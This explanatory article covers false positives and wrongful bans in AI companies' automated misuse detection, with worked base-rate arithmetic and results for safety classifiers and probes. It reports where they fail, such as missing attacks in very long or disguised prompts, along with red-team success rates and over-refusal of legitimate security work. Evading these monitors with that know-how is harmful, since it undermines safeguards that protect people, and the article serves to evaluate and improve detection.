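# False positives and wrongful bans in automated detection of AI misuse

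## How AI companies detect misuse, and the ways detection can go wrong

Misuse detection is the automated search for people who want an AI model's help in doing harm. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run software that scans users' messages and the models' replies and flags whatever looks dangerous. Staff or other software then review what was flagged, and some of the users lose their accounts. Detection can miss someone who is planning harm. It can also flag someone who is doing nothing wrong, such as a novelist writing a poisoning scene or a security tester whose job is to break into computers. Flagging an innocent user is a *false positive*, and penalizing the user as a result is *wrongful enforcement*.

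*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind research agenda, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Company rules cover more than this. Anthropic also bans accounts opened from countries it does not serve, so the 11.4 million bans it reports for the first half of 2026 in *System Trust and Reporting* are not a count of people who sought help with harm.

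AI companies have to search for misuse automatically because they have so many users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September. If its systems wrongly flagged one in ten thousand of them in a given week, that would be 120,000 people. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). No staff could read that much text, so people review only what a program has already flagged.

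### From a conversation to a ban

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a program that checks a company's servers for a known security flaw. The request could come from the company's own security staff or from an intruder, and the words might be the same in both cases.

The first program to handle the request is a *classifier*, which sorts text into categories. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that the company has prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of harm. Shah and colleagues mention other designs, including classifiers that output a probability of harm and methods that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, uses classifiers that assign a severity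 level to both the user's prompt and the model's reply. Hash-matching, which needs no such judgement, reduces an uploaded image to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. In the example, suppose the classifier for cyberattacks gives the request a score of 0.83 out of 1.

A score has no effect until the company sets a *threshold*. With the threshold at 0.8, the request receives a *flag*, an automated mark that it may be misuse, but at 0.9 it would not be flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious requests but also more innocent ones, because their scores overlap.

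Flags then accumulate on the account. Microsoft says its system considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. Looking across an account can also reveal misuse that no single message would. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a program summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. The company gives automated influence operations as an example of something that may look like a violation only in aggregate. The user in the example might ask for the same program ten times, for ten different companies' servers. That would look more like an attack than a single request, but the user could also be a consultant with ten clients.

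Flagged activity then goes to review. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement mainly about violence, OpenAI says trained staff read the activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They do this, according to OpenAI, because automated systems may pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent. The reviewer can find a violation, send the case for closer examination, or dismiss it.

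It is less clear how often a person checks a case before the user is penalised. A week after that statement, OpenAI updated a more general page, *Transparency & content moderation*, which says only that staff "may review" flagged content. The company's guide for software developers, *Safety checks*, describes a process with no human reviewer. OpenAI sorts incoming requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. An older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, described a mixture of automation and human review. Rules and thresholds trigger both automated actions and reviews, while staff audit the classifiers and decide the edge cases. A "review" may therefore mean that a person reads the conversation or that a second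 program counts flags.

The last step is *enforcement*, meaning action against the account. OpenAI and Anthropic both use warnings, restrictions and termination, and OpenAI weighs the severity of the violation and any earlier ones. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI notifies the police if a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users of both companies can appeal.

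### Blocked replies, flagged accounts and banned accounts

People who complain that an AI company "flagged" them may mean any of three things, and the costs are very different.

A *blocked reply* stops one answer but doesn't affect the account. OpenAI may hold back the first words of a response while it runs an extra check, and if the response fails the check, the user doesn't see it. Anthropic can stop Claude from answering, but more often it steers the reply by adding instructions that the model reads along with the user's message. Microsoft describes its real-time filter on replies as separate from its analysis of patterns of abuse. These blocks also affect honest users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection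 to cybersecurity. The user loses some time, but can usually rephrase the request or do the task another way.

A *flagged account* stays open, but the company now regards its owner as a possible risk. A flag is not itself a penalty, though companies do attach consequences to it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. These include more "dual use" requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. An innocent security tester with a flagged account might find the model less helpful than a colleague does and never learn why.

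The user of a *banned account* loses all access to the service, and some bans are hard to undo. For example, OpenAI blocks an individual user of another company's product by blocking a code that the company attaches to that user's requests. According to the developer guide, OpenAI cannot currently unblock such a code.

A low error rate for one of these outcomes is not evidence about the error rates for the others. Wrongly blocking 1% of replies would be a nuisance, but wrongly banning 1% of users on a service with 1.2 billion of them would shut out about 12 million people.

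### The four cells and the basic rates

A detector that gives a yes-or-no answer can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A *confusion table* shows all four results. The one below is for an invented service with 1,000 users, 100 of them malicious. That share is unrealistically high, chosen only to keep the numbers round.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
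| Innocent users | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all users who really are malicious: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- *Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious users whom the system flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent users whom the system flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
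- *Precision* is the share of flagged users who really are malicious: 80 of 125, or 64%.

A false positive rate of 5% means that the system flags 5% of innocent users, but readers easily take it to mean that 5% of flags are wrong. In the example, 45 of the 125 flags are wrong, or 36%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 64%. An innocent user deciding whether to sign up would care about the false positive rate. Someone reviewing a flagged account needs the precision, because it gives the probability that the person behind the account has done anything wrong.

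Overall accuracy, the share of users classified correctly, is a poor guide here. The detector in the table classifies 935 of 1,000 users correctly, or 93.5%. A detector that never flagged anyone would catch no misuse but would still classify 900 of them correctly.

Precision is also easier to measure than recall. Staff can estimate precision by reviewing a sample of flagged accounts. Recall depends on the 20 malicious users who weren't flagged, and the company doesn't know which of the 875 unflagged accounts are theirs. To estimate recall, the company can run test attacks and count how many its system catches, but the estimate will be good only if the tests resemble real attacks. It can also read a random sample of unflagged traffic, though this turns up very little when misuse is rare.

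Sorting users into the four cells requires someone to judge who is malicious, and the answer depends on what reviewers are asking. OpenAI's reviewers ask whether the activity breaks the company's policies, and also whether the user may carry out an act of violence. Someone who tries to talk the model out of its safeguards from curiosity breaks OpenAI's rule against circumventing them, but may have no wish to hurt anyone. If so, the flag is correct about rule-breaking but a false positive for danger. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says which of the two it counted.

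### Every rate needs a unit

A false positive rate of 0.1% could refer to messages, exchanges (one user message and the model's reply), whole conversations or accounts. No fixed formula converts one of these rates into another.

If 1,000 innocent users each have 100 exchanges with a chatbot in a month, and a classifier wrongly flags 100 of those 100,000 exchanges, its false positive rate per exchange is 0.1%. If each flag lands on a different person, the rate per account is 10%. If all the flags land on two people, a virologist and a security tester whose daily work repeatedly triggers the classifier, the rate per account is 0.2%. The classifier performs equally well in both cases, but in the second, each person flagged bears a much heavier burden.

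Recall also depends on whether it is measured per message or per account. If an attacker sends 50 malicious messages and the classifier catches five, recall per message is only 10%. But if one flag is enough to send the account to a reviewer, the system has found the attacker. A company that quoted its recall per account beside its false positive rate per exchange would be reporting the better-looking version of each, and the two figures together would not describe how any detector performs.

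When AI companies enforce their rules against business customers, they may act on a whole account rather than one person. Many companies build products on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. One API account can carry the traffic of thousands of people. Anthropic ties its warnings to API customers to thresholds for violations across the entire account, and OpenAI's seven-day sequence also applies to the whole organisation. A few abusive users can therefore put everyone else's access to the product at risk. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers send a stable code for each user, which lets it block one person without cutting off the organisation. Anthropic can also pause an organisation over unusual activity while a member's own account remains in good standing, so a count of banned accounts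 would not include that member.

### Why bans appear in safety cases

A developer may also rely on its bans as evidence that a model is safe to release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a given use. Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In an inability case, tests show that the model could not cause the harm even if someone tried. In the other kind, the model does have the dangerous capability, so the developer must show that its safeguards hold. Evidence for the safeguards comes largely from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to get harmful help from the model. An attacker who is banned partway through has to get another account and start again, and may give up. The developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) therefore assesses account banning separately and adjusts the red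 team's results to allow for it. The size of that adjustment should depend on the recall of the detection behind the bans, measured per account and against people trying to evade it. Recall depends in turn on where the company sets its threshold, and therefore on how many innocent users it is willing to flag.

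## Why most flags are false when misuse is rare

The number of innocent people a detector flags depends on its false positive rate and on how many innocent people use the service. On a large AI service almost everyone is innocent, so even a very low rate can produce far more false flags than there are malicious users. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the share of flags that are correct.

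### One thousand malicious accounts in 100 million

Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people who want help with serious harm. The prevalence of misuse is then 1 in 100,000. The service's detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, both measured per account.

The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 malicious accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 innocent ones, which is 99,999. Of the 100,899 flags, 900 are correct, so the precision is about 0.9%. A reviewer who opened flagged accounts at random would look at about 112 for each malicious one.

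A flag is still useful evidence. It raises the chance that an account is malicious from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 112, which is a good reason to look at the account more closely. But a company that banned every flagged user would ban 111 innocent users for each malicious one.

The absence of a flag is weaker evidence of innocence than it seems. Only 100 of the 99.9 million unflagged accounts are malicious, so 99.9999% of them are innocent, but so are 99.999% of all accounts, flagged or not.

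Writing the true flags and all the flags as shares of the total number of accounts gives a general formula for precision:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

This is Bayes' theorem applied to flags. Textbooks usually write it as P(malicious | flag) = P(flag | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(flag), where the vertical bar means "given". P(flag | malicious) is the recall, P(malicious) is the prevalence, and P(flag) is the share of all accounts the detector flags, rightly or wrongly.

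The formula does not include the size of the service. The same detector would have the same precision on a service with one million accounts, ten of them malicious, but it would flag about 1,000 innocent people instead of 100,000.

### The same calculation in odds

The formula is easier to use with odds, here the number of malicious accounts for each innocent one. Dividing the true flags by the false flags gives:

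posterior odds = prior odds × (recall / false positive rate)

In the example, the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 99,999 before a flag (the prior odds). The detector is 900 times as likely to flag a malicious account as an innocent one (90% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900. The odds after the flag (the posterior odds) are 900 to 99,999, or about 1 to 111.

For half of all flags to be correct, a flag would have to multiply the odds of misuse by 99,999, bringing them to 1 to 1. With a recall of 90%, that requires a false positive rate of about nine in a million, 111 times lower than the detector's 0.1%. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

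Improving recall to catch all 1,000 malicious accounts at the same false positive rate would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold instead would raise it to 8.3%.

The table below gives the precision of a detector with 90% recall.

| Prevalence | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 90% | 99% |
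| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The same values repeat along the diagonals because, when misuse is rare, precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of prevalence to the false positive rate. If misuse becomes ten times rarer, the false positive rate must fall tenfold to keep precision the same. As a rule of thumb, most flags are false unless the false positive rate is lower than the prevalence.

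The decline is just as steep for detectors that researchers have built and measured. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) covers detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. When one input in ten was an attack, 89% of the flags from the better of two trained detectors were correct. That share would fall to 43% if one input in 100 were an attack, and to 7% at one in 1,000. These figures imply that a flag multiplies the odds that an input is an attack by about 75. At one attack in 100,000 inputs, only about one flag in 1,300 would be correct.

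### Computer intrusions and spies

Computer security researchers were writing about this problem by the late 1990s. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms would limit intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's records for signs of a break-in, more than missed attacks would. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition it tests for is. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. A longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

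Axelsson imagined intrusion detection at a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each leaves traces in ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

If the system detects every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it detects a more realistic 70% of intrusions, that share falls only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, just 2% of alarms are real, even if the system detects every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor was the ability to suppress false alarms, and that a useful system would need a false alarm rate below about 1 in 100,000.

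Axelsson worried less about the officer's workload than about whether the officer would keep trusting the alarm. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day, counting each group of ten records as one event, and at most two real ones. Someone could check them all, but Axelsson expected that nobody would still care when the alarm went off. There were no experiments on security staff to support this, so Axelsson relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and other plants. It seemed to show that most people lose faith in an alarm well before it is wrong half the time.

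Axelsson acknowledged that the argument depends on guesses, including the two intrusions a day and the use of ten records as the unit. It also doesn't prove that good detection is impossible. Several systems in published tests had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, but a few came close to the required performance. One of these performed best in a test of systems that look for known attack patterns, though Axelsson left open whether it would do as well outside the test.

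Progress since then has been slow. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that false alarm rates had fallen at best about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by much more. Erbacher calculated that an organisation with a false alarm rate of 0.37% and 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day would need about 37,000 analysts on duty at once to examine every false alarm. That total comes from treating each packet, a small unit of network data, as a separate case. Erbacher notes that the problem is less severe for systems that analyse whole sessions.

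Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. One is the share of innocent cases that set off an alarm, and another is the share of alarms that are false. In the example with 100 million accounts, the first is 0.1% and the second is 99.1%.

A false alarm about a network packet wastes some of an analyst's time, but a person who is wrongly flagged can lose their job. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether government agencies should use lie detectors to screen their staff for spies. It calculated the results at two thresholds for a hypothetical 10,000 employees, ten of them spies.

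| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| Set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 | 4.9% |

At the second threshold, 1,559 fewer loyal employees fail the test, but six more spies pass. Even so, 95% of the people who fail are loyal. The council assumed a more accurate test than its evidence supported, so real results would probably be worse.

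At the first threshold, the polygraph flags 16% of innocent people, while the detector in the example flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. But the spies are 100 times more common than the malicious accounts. These differences largely cancel out, so precision is below 1% in both cases.

The National Research Council advised that if agencies used the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, not as grounds for acting against an employee. It noted that doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test for people who test positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up. An AI company can at least run a second, more careful check on the conversations it has flagged.

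### Why accuracy and ROC area hide the problem

At its second threshold, the polygraph classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The detector for 100 million accounts is 99.9% accurate, but one that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate. Accuracy gives every correct decision the same weight, and in both cases nearly all the correct decisions are about innocent people who were easy to classify.

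Researchers often evaluate a detector by the area under its *ROC curve*, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. An area of 1 means that some threshold separates malicious from innocent cases perfectly, and an area of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing. The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one.

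Recall is calculated only from the malicious cases and the false positive rate only from the innocent ones, so prevalence does not affect either. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases, a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. When ten of the cases are positive, precision is 60%. When only five are positive, precision falls to 33%, although recall, the false positive rate and accuracy all stay the same.

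Almost all of the area under an ROC curve also comes from thresholds that no company could use. The horizontal axis shows false positive rates from 0 to 100%, but the detector in the example needs a rate of nine in a million for half its flags to be correct. On a plot ten centimetres wide, that point is less than a thousandth of a millimetre from the left edge.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how misleading the ROC area can be. They tested programs that read an AI agent's action log and judge whether instructions planted by an attacker have taken control of the agent. One detector had a respectable ROC area of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. With attacks in 0.1%, it would be 0.4%. In the eleven published evaluations they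 audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, so those evaluations would not have revealed the base-rate problem.

A *precision-recall curve* shows the effect of low prevalence because it plots precision instead of the false positive rate. The detector for 100 million accounts would appear at a recall of 90% and a precision of 0.9%, close to the bottom of the plot. Random flagging, the baseline for both curves, gives an ROC area of 0.5 at any prevalence, but its precision equals the prevalence. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) compares the two curves for a detector facing 100 innocent cases for each malicious one. The ROC curve looks excellent, with a recall of 99% at a false positive rate of 1%, yet the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. The paper also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences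 and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part.

However, the curve depends on the share of malicious cases in the test data. If half of the test cases were malicious, the detector for 100 million accounts would show a precision of 99.9%. Evaluators have to use a realistic share or, as Abbasi and colleagues did, put a realistic prevalence into Bayes' theorem.

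McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, showed that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally better than the area under the ROC curve for comparing detectors when positive cases are rare. It can also unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common, so a company that relied on it might prefer a detector that does better on cyberattacks to one that does better on a rarer and more dangerous kind of misuse. Whichever measure it uses to rank detectors, the company still needs the precision at the threshold it plans to use to find out how many flags will be wrong.

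### If nobody knows the prevalence

The prevalence of 1 in 100,000 is an invented figure. A company may not know its real prevalence, and it cannot work it out by counting flags. If the false positive rate in the example were 0.101% instead of 0.1%, there would be 1,000 more false flags, which is more than the total number of true ones. A tiny error in estimating the false positive rate could therefore make misuse look twice as common as it is, or make it look as if there were none.

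Counting users in severe mental distress poses the same measurement problem, though these users are not misusing anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that, with events this rare, small differences in measurement could significantly change the reported numbers. It compared the task to testing for a rare disease and acknowledged that useful recall meant tolerating some false positives.

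Estimates differ far more when researchers define misuse differently. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can foresee unethical actions, assumes that about 8% of user queries are malicious. It calculates that 44% of flags would be correct with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. At that prevalence, the detector in the 100-million-account example would have a precision of almost 99%. But the 8% is a share of queries, not of accounts, and one of its two sources is about toxic language, so the figure may include insults from users who don't want help with serious harm.

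Uncertainty about prevalence therefore has a large effect on the exact precision, but less effect on whether most flags are false. If the example had 10,000 malicious accounts instead of 1,000, precision would rise from 0.9% to 8.3%. It would reach 50% only with about 111,000 malicious accounts. Even if the company had underestimated the number of malicious accounts a hundredfold, slightly more than half of its flags would still be false.

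A rough upper limit may therefore be enough. The National Research Council accepted that base rates are never known in screening, but argued that they can be estimated within bounds. The FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if US security agencies had ten times as many major threats as the press had reported, the base rate would be far below 1%. The council also stressed that the rate depends on the offence. Telling a partner something classified is probably far more common than espionage. Similarly, trying to get round a chatbot's rules is presumably more common than trying to build a weapon, so a company would need a separate estimate for each kind of misuse.

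*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes that evaluations of defences against deepfake fraud report precision at a stated base rate. An AI company could likewise report the precision of its misuse detection at low, middle and high estimates of how common misuse is.

Once a detector is running, the company can also measure precision without knowing the prevalence, by reviewing a random sample of flags. In a sample of 1,000 from the example, reviewers would expect to find about nine malicious accounts. The count could easily be five or thirteen by chance, but either would still show a precision far below 50%. This works only if the reviewers can tell who is malicious. Before launch, the company has only test results, so it has to assume a prevalence to estimate precision.

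### If misuse is concentrated in some groups

An average prevalence for the whole service can also mislead. Most people who want help breaking into computers will be among the users who ask about computer security, and few among those who ask only for recipes. A flag should count for more in the first group because the prior odds of misuse are higher.

The National Research Council considered a lie detector test that catches half of the guilty. If police use it on a group of suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty. If an employer uses the same test on staff of whom one in 1,000 is guilty, only 0.4% of those who fail are guilty. The council found that the base rate affected these percentages far more than the test's accuracy or threshold did.

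Suppose that one million of the 100 million accounts in the example regularly discuss computer security, and that these include half of the malicious accounts. If the detector performs as well on these accounts as on the rest, the results are as follows.

| Group | Malicious accounts | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million security accounts | 500 | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |
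| 99 million other accounts | 500 | 450 | about 99,000 | 0.5% |
| All accounts | 1,000 | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |

Dividing the accounts into groups leaves the totals unchanged, so the company benefits only if it then treats the groups differently. If it acted only on flags from the security group, it would catch half as many malicious users but act against 99% fewer innocent ones. Alternatively, it could require stronger evidence before acting against users outside that group.

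However, the detector will probably not perform equally well in both groups. Innocent security work looks more like an attack than a recipe request does, so the false positive rate is likely to be higher in the group where misuse is more common. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests of hijacked agents, the detector with the ROC area of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Hijacked agents are not malicious users, but if the false positive rate for the million security accounts were higher by the same factor, precision for those accounts would fall from 31% to about 12%.

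For half the flags in a group to be correct at the original false positive rate of 0.1%, the company would need to find a group of about 900,000 accounts that contained all 1,000 malicious ones. If the group's false positive rate were 0.3%, it could have no more than about 300,000 accounts.

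## What classifiers catch at a tolerable false positive rate

Developers of misuse classifiers usually decide what false positive rate they can accept, then measure how much misuse the classifier catches at that rate. The result depends heavily on which innocent conversations they test it on and whether they count messages, sessions or accounts.

### How developers set a threshold

To set a threshold, a developer runs the classifier on harmless conversations and ranks them by score. With 10,000 conversations and a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so that ten conversations lie above it. The developer then runs the classifier on known examples of misuse and calculates the recall, which is the share that score above the same threshold.

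Confirming a very low false positive rate takes a lot of data. In the example with 100 million accounts, half of the flags would be correct at a false positive rate of about nine in a million, but 10,000 conversations are far too few to measure a rate that low. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a classifier flags none of *n* harmless conversations, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below nine in a million, a developer would need about 330,000 harmless conversations without a single flag.

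Live traffic provides numbers on that scale, though without labels. Labels hardly matter when misuse is rare, because almost all the traffic is innocent and the share that the classifier flags (the flag rate) nearly equals the false positive rate. The detector in the example flags 100,899 of 100 million accounts, so its flag rate is 0.1009% and its false positive rate is 0.1%. The two rates differ substantially only when the false positive rate is about as low as the prevalence. If the false positive rate were nine in a million, the flag rate would be twice that.

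A classifier's flag rate also limits its precision. Correct flags cannot outnumber malicious cases, so precision cannot exceed the prevalence of malicious cases divided by the flag rate. If one case in 100,000 is malicious and the classifier flags one in 1,000, at most 1% of its flags can be correct, even with perfect recall.

### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, refused 0.38% of production traffic, or about one query in 260. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a shadow deployment of its successor, which scored real traffic without affecting the replies. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or one in 2,000. If one query in 100,000 were malicious,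 at most 2% of those flags could be correct.

The new design probably explains only a small part of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a version of the older design, with separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's reply, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. The final system's clearer advantage is that it uses about a twenty-ninth of the older design's compute.

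These figures also show how far production traffic can differ from calibration data. The team set the thresholds for the older design and one of the intermediate ones so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the intermediate one 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but the first was almost twice the second.

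The paper gives no recall for real malicious users. Instead, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to get a model to answer eight weapons-related questions. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. But with only one success, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the older design's rate. A success rate per attempt is also different from a miss rate per attacker, which matters when a developer uses red-teaming as evidence in a safety case.

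A second test comes closer to measuring recall. The team replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming against several classifiers, each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. One of these was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it protects instead of the text. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe, nearly as few as against a classifier built from a separate language model, which uses much more compute. However, because the exchanges were replayed, the attackers could not adapt to the new classifiers. All the classifiers had the same false positive rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so it could wrongly refuse a chemist more often.

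### Ordinary traffic and hard negatives

A developer can detect that problem by measuring false positives separately on hard negatives, the harmless cases that resemble misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. The hard negatives included requests to explain a famous data breach or check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from students on security training sites. The ordinary prompts in the test were about coding.

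The table compares two of the probes with two Gemini models instructed to classify the same inputs. Google chose the first probe for further study, and an automated search produced the second. The unit is one input, which may be a single prompt or a multi-turn conversation.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Recall, short attacks | Recall, attacks over several turns | Recall, automated red-teaming |
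|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 91% | 74% | 58% |
| Probe from automated search | 0.1% | 5.4% | 90% | 68% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 84% | 79% | 66% |

The selected probe flagged hard negatives about ten times as often as it flagged ordinary prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged them 47 times as often. The probes' gap was partly deliberate, because Kramár and colleagues regarded occasional flags on harmless security questions as acceptable. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted total of errors instead of fixing a false positive rate in advance. A false flag on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false flag on a hard negative.

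Gaps of this size weaken the case for concentrating on groups where misuse is common. A tenfold increase in the false positive rate would cut precision among the million security accounts in the example from 31% to about 4%. A 47-fold increase would cut precision to about 1%, barely above the 0.9% for the service as a whole.

Recall varied just as much with the kind of attack. The selected probe caught 91% of short attack prompts but only 58% of those that an automated red-teamer had disguised. No classifier in the test was best on every kind of data.

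Prompt length caused the worst failures. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts close to a million tokens long. Two of the probes each caught about 90% of short attacks and flagged around 1% or less of ordinary short prompts. On long prompts, one missed 88% of attacks, and the other caught every attack but flagged 82% of ordinary prompts.

### A cyber probe at two thresholds

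Recall can fall quickly when a company tolerates fewer false positives, as results from the American developer Reflection AI show. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Iris, a probe built for the company's model Beam. The team tested Iris on records of 6,282 sessions in which a model ran commands and used tools as an agent. A language model had divided each record into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled the chunks harmful or harmless. For comparison, the team had Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, score the same chunks.

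The team set two thresholds for each monitor, one to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate calibration set and one to flag at most 1%. Many of the calibration sessions were hard because they involved security work. The results on the test sessions were as follows.

| | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
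| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5% setting, Iris caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, but Iris also flagged more of the harmless chunks. Over whole sessions, the two monitors were almost level, at 94.1% and 92.6%. Iris's advantage at this setting was mainly in finding the harmful part of a session. That is more valuable to a company that wants to stop a reply before the user sees it than to one that only needs to decide which users to investigate.

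Most of the false positives on chunks came from sessions that contained misuse. Iris flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those sessions and 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions. When the team read some of the flagged chunks from the harmful sessions, many seemed harmful, so their "harmless" labels may have been wrong.

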